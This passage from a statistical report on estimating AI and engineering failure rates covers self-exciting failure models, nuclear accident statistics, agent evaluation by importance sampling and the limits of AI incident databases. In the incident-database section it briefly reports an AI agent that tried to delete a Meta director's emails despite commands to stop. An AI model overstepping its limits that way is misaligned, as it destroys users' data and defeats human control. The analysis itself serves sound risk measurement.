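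Letting the baseline vary is a remedy, but a baseline that follows every rise and fall in the number of failures will include failures that earlier ones triggered, which pushes the estimated branching ratio towards zero. Filimonov and Sornette point out that the estimate is also lowered by leaving out events from before the record starts, because their effects continue into the period it covers.

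Daily traffic patterns can easily make it look as if one road accident triggers another. Göttlich and Schillinger (2024), in *Data-inspired modeling of accidents in traffic flow networks using the Hawkes process*, examined about 30,000 accidents in part of southern England in 2018. They found that gaps of up to six minutes between accidents were more common than a constant rate would predict, and took this as a sign of self-excitation, in which one accident makes others more likely. Rush hours would produce the same pattern. The two earlier studies they cite, of London and Rome, attributed only 6–10% of accidents to earlier ones.

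Rough timestamps can also create false clusters. Filimonov and Sornette simulated independent events at seven a second, grouped them into one-second packets as a stock exchange might, and then spread each packet over a millisecond. The fitted branching ratio was 0.86. Incident logs have the same weakness when staff fill them in afterwards. In the hospital data of Brisley and colleagues, most times were rounded to five minutes, and 11% of incidents shared their five-minute interval with another, so the researchers used a version of the model that counts incidents per interval instead of relying on exact times.

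### Cyber attacks and newly disclosed vulnerabilities

Adding records of a shared cause to the model can reduce false contagion. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) does this for cyber attacks. An attack can encourage others, but many attackers may also exploit the same newly published software vulnerability. The model's intensity therefore has a baseline, a fading jump for each past attack and a separate fading jump for each vulnerability disclosed.

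The first test of the method used simulated data with a true branching ratio of 0.71. Leaving out the external events gave an estimate of 1.04, which would imply attacks growing without limit. Including them gave 0.69.

They then fitted the model to 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public database of cyber attacks, using three increasingly broad lists of vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerabilities included | Number disclosed in 2021 | Estimated branching ratio |
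|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61 |
| Those linked to attacks in Hackmageddon | 128 | 0.58 |
| All those known to have been exploited | 175 | 0.56 |
| US national database, above a severity threshold | 17,829 | 0.36 |

The share of attacks attributed to earlier attacks fell from 61% to 36%, while the estimated long-run average stayed at about seven attacks a day in all four models. An insurer that needs only the average could use any of them. The difference in the share matters to someone deciding whether to spend money on patching vulnerabilities quickly or on containing attacks already under way.

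Even 0.36 may be too high, because the model leaves out other shared causes, such as a war or a newly popular criminal tool. It could also be too low. The national database adds about 49 vulnerabilities a day, and its daily ups and downs may partly reflect something else, such as the working week. Hackmageddon lists the date of each attack but not the hour, so the estimate can also depend on how an analyst spreads attacks over the day.

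AI operators could make the same comparison with their own records, using the known dates of model updates, changes to shared tools and the arrival of large new customers. If adding those dates to the statistical model sharply lowers the branching ratio, much of the apparent contagion came from those changes.

### Errors in a driverless car's perception system

Contagion is easier to study when engineers know the path an error can take. A driverless car, for example, first collects data with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Software then detects objects in the images and the laser data, and a final stage combines the two to work out where each object is. Fog might spoil an image, which might make the software miss another car, and the final stage might then get that car's position wrong or leave it out.

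In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish primary errors, which arise within a stage, from propagated errors, which are caused by faulty input from an earlier stage. They split each stage's error intensity into one part for each kind of error. An earlier version of their approach used a Hawkes process with several stages but allowed only one component per stage, so it could not represent a camera and a lidar working side by side.

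An error log does not record whether each error is primary or propagated. Image quality does not settle the question either, because software can miss a car in a perfect image and find one in a poor image. The fitting procedure therefore estimates the probability that each error is primary or propagated, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

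Errors in this system can cause errors only in later stages. If each camera error triggered an average of 0.5 detection errors, and each of those triggered an average of 0.5 position errors, a camera error would lead on average to 0.75 further errors, and the chain would end there. As long as errors do not trigger others within their own stage, a one-way chain cannot grow without limit, however likely each error is to cause others. A coding agent lacks this limit because a false belief can lead to a bad edit, which can lead to another false belief.

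Shared causes are a problem here too. Fog can spoil the image and also hide the car from the lidar, so errors in both might look as though one had spread to the other. Pan, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a driving simulator in which they could insert errors at chosen times and with chosen probabilities, for example by adding noise to images or deleting some of the lidar data. A hidden shared cause such as fog cannot explain any rise in detection errors after an inserted error, and the same is true of the errors inserted into language models' histories.

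The simulator also provides far more errors than road tests could, but the estimates depend on how closely its roads and the inserted errors resemble real ones. Random noise in an image may affect detection quite differently from fog, so an estimate of how far errors spread in the simulator needs checking against real drives before anyone uses it to predict failures on the road.

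## Repairs, new versions and the fading value of old evidence

A Hawkes process has no term for repairs, so a failure can only raise its intensity. To account for repairs, an analyst can model them directly or give less weight to older evidence.

### Removing faults one at a time

Salako and Zhao mention a large family of software reliability growth models, which predict how a continuously running program will behave as its developers fix it. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the earliest in 1972. Their program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ. Every failure exposes one fault, and the developers remove it at once without adding another. After i repairs, the intensity is

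φ × (N − i)

Ten faults at 0.05 failures a month each give an intensity of 0.5 failures a month. Repairing three of the faults lowers it to 0.35. Only a repair changes the intensity, so a year without failures leaves it unchanged.

N is unknown, so the analyst estimates it from the gaps between failures. If repairs are working, the gaps should grow. In the agent service's log they shrink, from 7.5 months to 0.8 and then 0.3, and the best-fitting N is infinite. The model then has infinitely many faults, each adding an infinitely small amount to the intensity, so repairs achieve nothing and the intensity stays at 0.3 a month. If the log were reversed, with failures at 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5 months, the best estimate would be that the service started with exactly three faults and now has none. Because the estimate can change this much, three failures are far too few to rely on.

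The assumption that all faults are equally large is also doubtful. Users tend to run into the large ones first, so early repairs may lower the intensity a lot and later ones hardly at all.

In 1973, Bev Littlewood and John Verrall proposed a model that dropped the count of faults and allowed for repairs that make a program less reliable. Each repair gives the program a new failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter ψ(i), where i is the number of repairs. The analyst chooses a function ψ that rises with i, so the average failure rate, a/ψ(i), falls over time, but any single repair can raise the actual rate. If a is 1 and a repair lowers the average from 0.5 failures a month to 0.45, as the first repair does in the Jelinski-Moranda example, there is a 47% chance that the new rate is higher than the old one.

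In this model, time without failures lowers the expected failure rate. After t months without a failure since the last repair, the expected rate is a / (ψ(i) + t), which is the gamma-Poisson update restarted after each repair. In the example, 1.4 months without a failure would lower the estimate from 0.45 to 0.28.

The power-law model leaves out repairs altogether and describes only the trend. It grew out of a pattern that James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed in 1964 in the failure records of several machines. The expected number of failures by time t is

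c × t^k

Failures are becoming rarer if k is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1. For n failures at times tᵢ in a record of length T, the best-fitting k is n / Σ ln(T / tᵢ). For the agent service, k is 4.8, which indicates a steep deterioration. The fitted curve predicts 1.7 failures in month 11, compared with 0.3 from the plain average. But the 95% confidence interval for k runs from 0.99 to 11.6, which barely includes 1, so the log is still compatible with no trend.

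### Why trained models are hard to repair

These models suit systems in which an engineer can identify the faulty part. In a neural network, a very large number of numerical weights contribute to every answer, and a tendency to delete the wrong file is not stored in any single one, so there is no obvious N to estimate. Retraining adjusts many weights together, which means that correcting one behaviour can make another worse, and the correction may work only for requests similar to those in the new training data.

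The Littlewood-Verrall model handles repairs best, because it allows for some that make the system worse. It still assumes that repairs help on average and that the improvement follows a schedule the analyst has chosen. The power-law model assumes that risk changes smoothly, but an operator may replace the entire AI model overnight.

A growth model could reasonably describe failures in an AI service's ordinary code, such as the agent company's permission check. Using one to describe failures of the language model that selects which actions to attempt would be much harder to defend.

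### Discounting by age

An analyst who can't model the changes can still assume that old evidence is less relevant. The simplest method multiplies each month's failures and exposure by a discount factor once for every month of age. With a factor of 0.8, month 10 has weight 1, month 9 has weight 0.8 and month 8 has weight 0.64. The agent service's three failures then count as 0.64 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.24, and its million tasks count as 446,000. The estimated failure rate rises from 3 to 5.0 per million tasks.

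The company should apply the same discount to both numbers. If it discounted only the failures, the rate would fall to 2.2 per million, and any service would seem to improve just by getting older.

| Monthly discount factor | Weighted failures | Weighted tasks | Failures per million tasks | Months of undiscounted data with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 10 |
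| 0.9 | 2.61 | 651,000 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 446,000 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 200,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

The last column shows how much precision is lost by discounting if the true rate has been constant. A factor of 0.8 makes the standard error 17% larger than that of a plain average. The loss grows as the log gets longer, because the plain average keeps getting more precise, while the discounted estimate never becomes more precise than a plain average over nine months.

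Discounted estimates also fluctuate more. A fourth failure on the last day of month 10 would raise the plain rate from 3 to 4 per million and the discounted rate from 5.0 to 7.3. If there were no fourth failure by the end of month 11, the plain rate would drop to 2.7 and the discounted rate to 3.9.

Bayesian analysts can discount old evidence by multiplying both parameters of a gamma distribution by the discount factor before they add each new month's data. This step widens the distribution but doesn't change the estimated rate. The shape parameter, a, shrinks in every month without a failure. One failure multiplies the estimate by about 1 + 1/a, so a longer quiet period leads to a larger proportional increase when the next failure occurs.

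Age is only a rough guide to relevance. If a company leaves its service unchanged for six months, a monthly factor of 0.8 removes nearly three quarters of the weight of evidence that may still be good. If the company replaced the underlying model yesterday, last month's tasks keep 80% of their weight even though they tested the old model.

### Discounting by version

The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, gives a whole block of old data a single weight w between 0 and 1:

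posterior ∝ original prior × (likelihood of old data)^w × likelihood of new data

In the gamma-Poisson model, this means multiplying the old failures and the old exposure by w. Suppose the agent company treats everything before its new permission check as old data. That gives three failures in 860,000 old tasks and none in 140,000 new ones. With the company's usual prior of one failure in a million tasks, the estimate is 2.0 failures per million tasks if w is 1, 1.6 if w is 0.5 and 0.9 if w is 0.

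The new data can't show which weight is right, because a run of 140,000 clean tasks is likely either way. Its probability is 88% if the analyst ignores the old record and 75% if the old record counts in full. The company would have to choose w by judging how much the repair changed. If the check was responsible for only one of the three failures, a low weight would be hard to justify.

When an analyst suspects that something changed but does not know when, change-point methods can estimate the date from the data. For the agent service, the best-fitting date is just before the first failure, with no failures before it and 1.2 a month afterwards. A change at that date, with those rates, makes the log 64 times as probable as a constant rate does. Much of that advantage comes from choosing the date and both rates to fit the log. If the analyst treats every date as equally likely and gives each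 of the two rates the company's prior, the log is only 1.7 times as probable with a change as without one.

Detecting a change point also does not identify its cause. Researchers have found change points in counts of AI incidents, for example, where better reporting can look the same as rising risk.

### How much should one meltdown change the estimate?

Nuclear power offers a longer record on which to compare these methods. In their 2012 working paper, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a list of ten core meltdowns between 1959 and 2011, counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one event. By then, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), or one meltdown per 1,450 reactor-years. Industry risk studies, which add up the probabilities of imagined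 sequences of failures, had estimated about one per 50,000 reactor-years for American reactors.

They estimated the meltdown rate under four models, first with data up to 2010 and then with 2011 added. The table shows their rates multiplied by 433, the number of reactors they assumed were operating.

| Model | Expected meltdowns a year worldwide, before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
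| Constant rate, data only | 0.27 | 0.29 | up 8% |
| Constant rate with a gamma prior | 0.18 | 0.19 | up 8% |
| Rate with a steady yearly trend | 0.004 | 0.014 | 3.3 times |
| Discounted evidence | 0.019 | 0.85 | 44 times |

The gamma prior came from a 1990 American risk study and had the same weight as observing one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. Fukushima changes the estimates of both constant-rate models only slightly, because it adds a tenth meltdown to the nine already counted. It has a larger effect on the trend model, which fits a decline of about 11% a year in the meltdown rate. By 2010, that model's estimated chance of a new meltdown was very low.

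The last model multiplies both gamma parameters by a discount factor each year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated this factor from the data as 0.814, which means evidence loses half its weight in about 3.4 years. The working paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase, but its results table shows a 44-fold increase. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's 2013 slides give an increase of about 50-fold.

Most of that jump comes from the discounting. The previous meltdown on the list was in 1989, so by 2010 the nine earlier meltdowns together counted as about 0.025 of a meltdown. Adding one new meltdown multiplies that total by 41, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. Each further year without a meltdown would have made the jump 23% larger, regardless of any change in reactor safety.

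The estimate after the accident is also hard to believe as a forecast. It implies 0.85 meltdowns a year, but the list contains nine in the 52 years before Fukushima, several of them at early or experimental reactors.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque thought that a very large increase could be realistic. By the 1980s, after the plant was built, researchers had documented earlier tsunamis of more than ten metres in the area, but the operator and the Japanese regulator ignored this evidence. Other plants may also stand in places more dangerous than their designers knew, under regulators just as weak. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, add that the industry's risk studies assume perfect compliance with safety rules, an assumption that Fukushima showed to be false.

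This is a good reason to raise the estimate, but it doesn't fit the model. If Fukushima revealed hazards that had existed for decades, the higher estimate should last until somebody fixes them. With a discount factor of 0.814, the weight of the accident falls by 19% a year even if nobody fixes the hazards.

A discount factor below 1 shows only that older data predict the present poorly. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also took theirs, which was significantly below 1, as evidence that meltdowns are not independent. But they had fitted this model without a time trend, so only discounting could account for the decline in the rate. Reactors that steadily became safer could produce the same result, even if no meltdown affected the chance of another.

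The estimate also depends on how an accident is defined. With a longer list that included less serious accidents, the estimated factor fell to 0.684. The published article, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), compared three definitions over 1952 to 2012 and found that the independence assumption failed once lesser accidents were included. The discounted model again gave a larger increase than the other models.

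### Fewer accidents, but not smaller ones

Some nuclear experts reject all such calculations because the industry changes its plants after each accident. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants, and Fukushima led designers to favour reactors that can stay cool for long periods without mains power. On this view, no two accidents happen to the same kind of plant, so their frequency means little. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* answers that insurers' customers also learn from their mistakes, yet insurers still find stable patterns.

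In that study, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette used a much broader list than the ten meltdowns, covering 174 events across the nuclear industry, including mines and fuel plants. They measured each event by its cost in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. For most of the analysis they kept only events that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

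Researchers studying events at nuclear reactors looked for abrupt changes in the rate of events instead of gradually giving old evidence less weight. Separate trends before and after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 fitted the frequency of events better than a single trend from 1970 to 2014. The rate was roughly stable after Chernobyl, and the researchers recommended an estimate of 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. They had seen the data before choosing the date, so the better fit somewhat overstates the evidence for a break in 1986.

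The size of events appeared to change earlier, after Three Mile Island in 1979. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but very expensive accidents became more likely relative to moderate ones. For the later period, they modelled the chance that an event costs more than x as

(x / $20 million)^(−α)

with α between 0.5 and 0.6. An α below 1 means that the average cost is mathematically infinite, and in practice that one or two accidents dominate the total. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events.

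With this model, the 2015 version of the study gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) extended the list to 216 events and lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years, with 388 reactors operating. For an accident like Three Mile Island, the period was 10 to 20 years.

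A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. They put the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion, which is 8,300 times the $20 million threshold. If α is 0.5, about 1.1% of events above the threshold would cost at least that much, and at one event a year, it would take 63 years to reach a 50% chance of one that costly. If α is 0.6, the share falls to about 0.45% and the time rises to 156 years. A small change in α therefore more than doubles the estimated time, even if the frequency of events is known exactly.

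Wheatley and colleagues conclude that the nuclear industry learned to prevent accidents but may have made the rare large ones worse. The fall in frequency is well supported, but the claim about size is weaker because operators also reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median size without any change in safety. Chernobyl and Fukushima make up 84% of the total cost, so the evidence about the largest accidents comes mainly from two events. The forecasts leave out any improvements since Fukushima.

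An AI operator could make the opposite mistake by tracking only the number of failures. If a new version halves the number of unauthorised actions but the remaining ones are more serious, a discounted failure rate would still improve.

For a fleet of 400 reactors, past accidents suggest one major accident every 25 years, while industry studies suggest one every 2,500 years. Bizet and Lévêque consider both figures biased. They calculate the expected cost of accidents in a best case and a worst case rather than choose a single probability, and a policymaker decides how much weight to give each case.

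### When a new version is no worse than the old one

An assessor who discounts old evidence gives it a weight without stating exactly why it is still relevant. The assessor can sometimes defend the more specific belief that the new version is no more likely to fail than the one it replaces. According to Salako and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2020 how conservative Bayesian inference can use this belief, both when a system replaces an older one and when a system moves to a new environment.

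The simplest form of the argument needs only addition. Suppose that, after a long clean record, an assessor is 95% sure that the old version fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. At worst, the two doubts don't overlap and add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version also fails at most once in 10,000 runs.

More testing of the old version can never raise this guarantee above 90%, because the doubt about the new version remains. Testing the new version can raise it further by reducing that doubt. By the formula for partial prior beliefs, an assessor who starts at 85% needs about 1,340 clean runs to be 95% sure that the new version fails less than once in 1,000. That is less than half the number the rule of three requires.

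Other researchers have developed the approach for driverless cars, whose software changes while they are still accumulating miles. Salako and Muhammad describe a method that uses safe driving from before an update as evidence about the updated car, assuming the update was an improvement. Another method also uses prior confidence that the car has no faults, so earlier driving can support a stronger claim when the car has driven few miles since the update.

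An assessor can use these methods to work out what follows if a new version is no worse than the old one, but needs separate evidence that it is no worse. When engineers make a small change to ordinary code, they can check which functions it affects. The assumption is much harder to justify for a retrained model, which might make fewer mistakes overall and still be worse at, say, recognising when a customer has withdrawn permission. Running both versions on the same tasks would help with common failures, but for rare ones the comparison needs as much testing as the original claim.

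### Learning from a weaker system's failures

An old version's failures may show where to look for failures in the new one, even if the old failure rate no longer applies. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early DeepMind study, used this idea to test two simulated agents, one driving a car around racetracks and the other keeping a humanoid body standing. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more attempts than the agent made in all of its training.

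Earlier in training, less capable versions of the same agents had failed much more often. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those failures to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the position of the body. They then drew many random starting conditions, tested the finished agent on the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

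| Agent | Attempts to find one failure, random testing | Attempts with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The figures are medians over five agents of each kind.

Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are when the tester deliberately chose dangerous conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this. Suppose 1% of starting conditions are dangerous, and the tester uses them in half of all tests. They then appear 50 times as often as they should, so each failure in them counts as one fiftieth of a failure. With a correction of this kind, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts to estimate the humanoid agent's failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000.

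The predictor only has to rank the starting conditions roughly correctly, not estimate how often the new agent fails. It can learn that ranking from a weak agent's results if the same conditions are difficult for both agents. If the stronger agent fails in a new way, the predictor may give low scores to the conditions where this happens. The importance sampling estimate would still be correct on average, provided that every condition has some chance of selection, but a test of limited length would usually miss the new failures and make the agent look safer than it is.

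Retesting the conditions that caused old failures is less reliable. Uesato and colleagues also started the finished agents from conditions in which they had failed during training. This often worked much better than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others. An AI company has the same problem when it reruns the prompts that broke its last model. If the new model passes them all, it may be safer, or its developers may have trained it on those prompts.

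Importance sampling has since become a standard way to speed up testing of driverless cars. Salako and Muhammad caution that such approaches typically need detailed data, fully specified priors or a validated simulator. Language models add another difficulty, because the correction requires knowing how often each kind of condition occurs in normal use, and nobody can list customers' requests to an agent as neatly as the shapes of a racetrack.

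Developers replace their leading models every few months, which leaves little time to build a new record. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. If the agent company changed models every four months, each would handle 400,000 tasks before being replaced. Even with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would still be 7.5 per million tasks. Small operators may therefore never learn much about a model from their own logs before it is replaced. They would have to rely on the provider's record, which comes from other customers with different tasks.

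## What AI incident records can and cannot show

An operator whose own log is too short could turn to public databases, which list thousands of AI incidents, mostly from news stories. The number that a database lists for a given year depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting chance

The reporting chance is the probability that a failure ends up in the database. Suppose people give AI agents 100 million tasks in one year, the agents fail 10 times per million tasks, and the reporting chance is 10%. The agents fail 1,000 times, and the database lists 100 incidents. The next year, use doubles, the failure rate halves, and the reporting chance rises to 30%. There are again 1,000 failures, but the database lists 300 incidents, three times as many as the year before, even though each task is half as likely to go wrong.

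A longer incident record would not separate the failure rate from the chance of reporting. If failures follow a Poisson process with rate λ, and each has the same independent chance q of reaching the database, recorded incidents follow a Poisson process with rate qλ. Ten failures per million tasks with a 10% reporting chance and two per million with a 50% chance both produce an average of one recorded incident per million tasks, so no record could be used to distinguish them. An analyst who knows the number of tasks can estimate qλ precisely and still know little about λ.

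A clean record is also weaker evidence when failures can go unnoticed. If the agent company notices only one failure in ten, the upper limit after its first seven months is 43 failures per million tasks, rather than 4.3.

If the chance that an incident gets reported stays the same, it doesn't affect a comparison between two years, but for AI that chance has probably changed. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the growth in recorded incidents is partly due to closer media scrutiny.

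### Press attention that looks like contagion

The reporting chance can also change within weeks. Suppose a chatbot fails at random 20 times a month, and a tenth of the failures reach a database, which gains two entries a month. One shocking case then sends reporters looking for others like it. The reporting chance jumps to 30%, and the extra 20 percentage points fade at a decay rate of 1 per month. After t months, the expected rate of new entries is

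2 + 4 × exp(−t)

When a shocking chatbot failure draws attention, the rate of recorded incidents can match the intensity of a Hawkes process with a baseline of 2, a jump of 4 and a decay rate of 1. The failure then seems to trigger four further incidents, although the chatbot fails no more often than before. If one entry in ten attracts this much attention, an analyst would estimate a branching ratio of about 0.4.

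That estimate would correctly describe the database, because one entry does lead to others. An editor could use it to predict next month's workload, but an operator would be wrong to take it as a reason to restart the chatbot after every failure.

A database can also attract press coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Incident Database blog post which claimed that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". The post drew on a database built largely from news stories. Four days later, the Guardian covered the post under a headline that called it a study.

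### How an incident gets into a database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on the safety records of aviation and nuclear power. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so it includes some near misses. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors combine those about the same event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. The number of incidents recorded therefore depends heavily on what these people happen to read.

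Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1,618. The numbering has since passed 1,780. The database had added between 101 and 109 incidents in each of the three previous quarters. If entries arrived at a constant rate, a jump that large would rarely happen by chance.

The clusters among the 148 new entries are largely due to what the editors chose to look for. While looking into reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton decided to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo. The editors also worked through older reports about driverless cars and chatbots. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

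Sorting the entries by incident date removes some of this distortion, but then the totals for past years keep changing. In early 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database (2026) added entries for Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024. The total for a recent year will usually be too low until the editors add the missing incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (an AI system led to harm), hazards (an AI system could plausibly lead to harm), and everything else. Before November 2024 the OECD used older machine-learning methods, and it is still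 reclassifying the earlier entries.

In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. Earlier that year, Mengesha and colleagues found that hazards made up over a third of the total. Many of the hazards are not failures of any AI system. Those dated 12 November include the unveiling of an Israeli cruise missile, a $30 million investment in a maker of drone software and a US Federal Reserve governor's warning about jobs.

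The total can also go down. It was about 17,630 when the OECD's newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,050 when the newest entry was dated 16 September. Old entries may have been reclassified. The difference between two totals is therefore not a reliable count of new incidents.

The monitor can also count one incident several times. It adds articles to an existing entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death might therefore produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third at the trial. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In a Hawkes model, repeated coverage of the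 same death would appear as one incident triggering the next.

Both databases miss far more failures than they duplicate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a failure has to pass: somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and the report must then reach the database and fit its definition. If half the failures that reached each step passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database. The real proportions are unknown and vary with the kind of harm. A shocking remark by a US chatbot has a good chance of passing every step, while a credit-scoring model's bias against certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little chance.

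The databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. One new entry describes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. The hypothetical agent company could add that situation to its tests without knowing how common it is. The number of genuine incidents on record also sets a minimum for the true number of failures.

### Shares and forecasts

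One way to adjust for growing press attention is to divide the number of AI incidents by the amount of AI news. OECD researchers found that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. But on the page for its incident monitor, the OECD says the share has gone down.

The stable share of AI news events that are incidents is good evidence against treating the rising count of incidents as proof of rising danger. But this share isn't a failure rate, because the number of news events doesn't measure how much people use AI. If investor enthusiasm doubled the number of AI news events while the number of incidents stayed the same, the share would halve even though no system had become safer. The failure rate could also fall while the share stayed the same, if use grew faster than news coverage.

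Shares of particular kinds of incident are even harder to interpret, because when one rises, others must fall. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD sorts its entries into 14 themes, some with a growing share of coverage and some with a shrinking one. MIT classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database by cause. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and scams rose. The number of capability or robustness failures may still have increased. In a similar classification, incidents in the category for unsafe or unreliable systems rose from 34 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, while their share fell from 23% to 19%.

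That second classification comes from a forecast of the database's annual totals. The forecasters fitted a Poisson model with a change of trend in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. Using only data from earlier years, they predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. Their central forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, and the 90% interval for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500.

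The database has so far grown at a pace similar to the forecast, adding 257 entries between February and July 2026. That is an annual rate of about 510, compared with a forecast of 438 for 2026, although some of the incidents happened in earlier years. But the model includes no measure of exposure or reporting, so a sixfold increase by 2030 could come entirely from wider use of AI or from more thorough editors. The forecast interval also deserves some caution, because the forecasters chose its width to cover the three test years, and their method does not allow the total to fall in the first forecast year.

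### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately instead of relying on raw counts. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The best evidence is an official register, such as one of vehicle crashes. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate.

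The changes between two periods then determine a category.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The main example in "Estimating AI Risk from a History of Failures" is the number of conversations in which a US user talks to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Since one entry can describe many conversations, the model also estimated how many each one covered. The estimated total rose from two conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

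Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. The first counts people at risk, not harmful answers, so it would measure exposure better than harm. The other ten entries for 2025 are six individual cases, three safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

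For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used figures from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all US chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, they estimated that about 60% of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

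| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an inadequate response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |

If these estimates are right, each conversation became safer while the number of entries grew sixfold. Greater exposure and a lower failure rate would together have multiplied entries by only 1.7, so the chance that an inadequate response led to an entry must have grown by a factor of about 3.6. That factor is very rough because the first year had only two entries, but it is close to the threefold rise in the invented example of AI agents.

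Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating. Allowing for an error of a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, they found a 58.6% probability that the trend was mitigating, a 9.8% probability that it was escalating, and a 31.6% probability that it had no clear classification. Harm can still increase under a mitigating trend, and here the estimated number of inadequate responses rose by 1.6 million.

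The fall from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, because the number of users affects harm and exposure equally and so cancels out of the share in the third row. OpenAI's tests used unusually difficult conversations, and there were no results for models older than GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that rival chatbots behaved in the same way. The estimates don't show how many people came to harm. Still, an analyst who doubts the result can see which assumption to check, which isn't possible with a raw count.

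The method works less well when people cause harm deliberately. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers do not disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attempts. For voice-cloning fraud, the researchers had to measure exposure by the number of potential targets rather than the number of people criminals had approached.

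### Checking the database against California's collision reports

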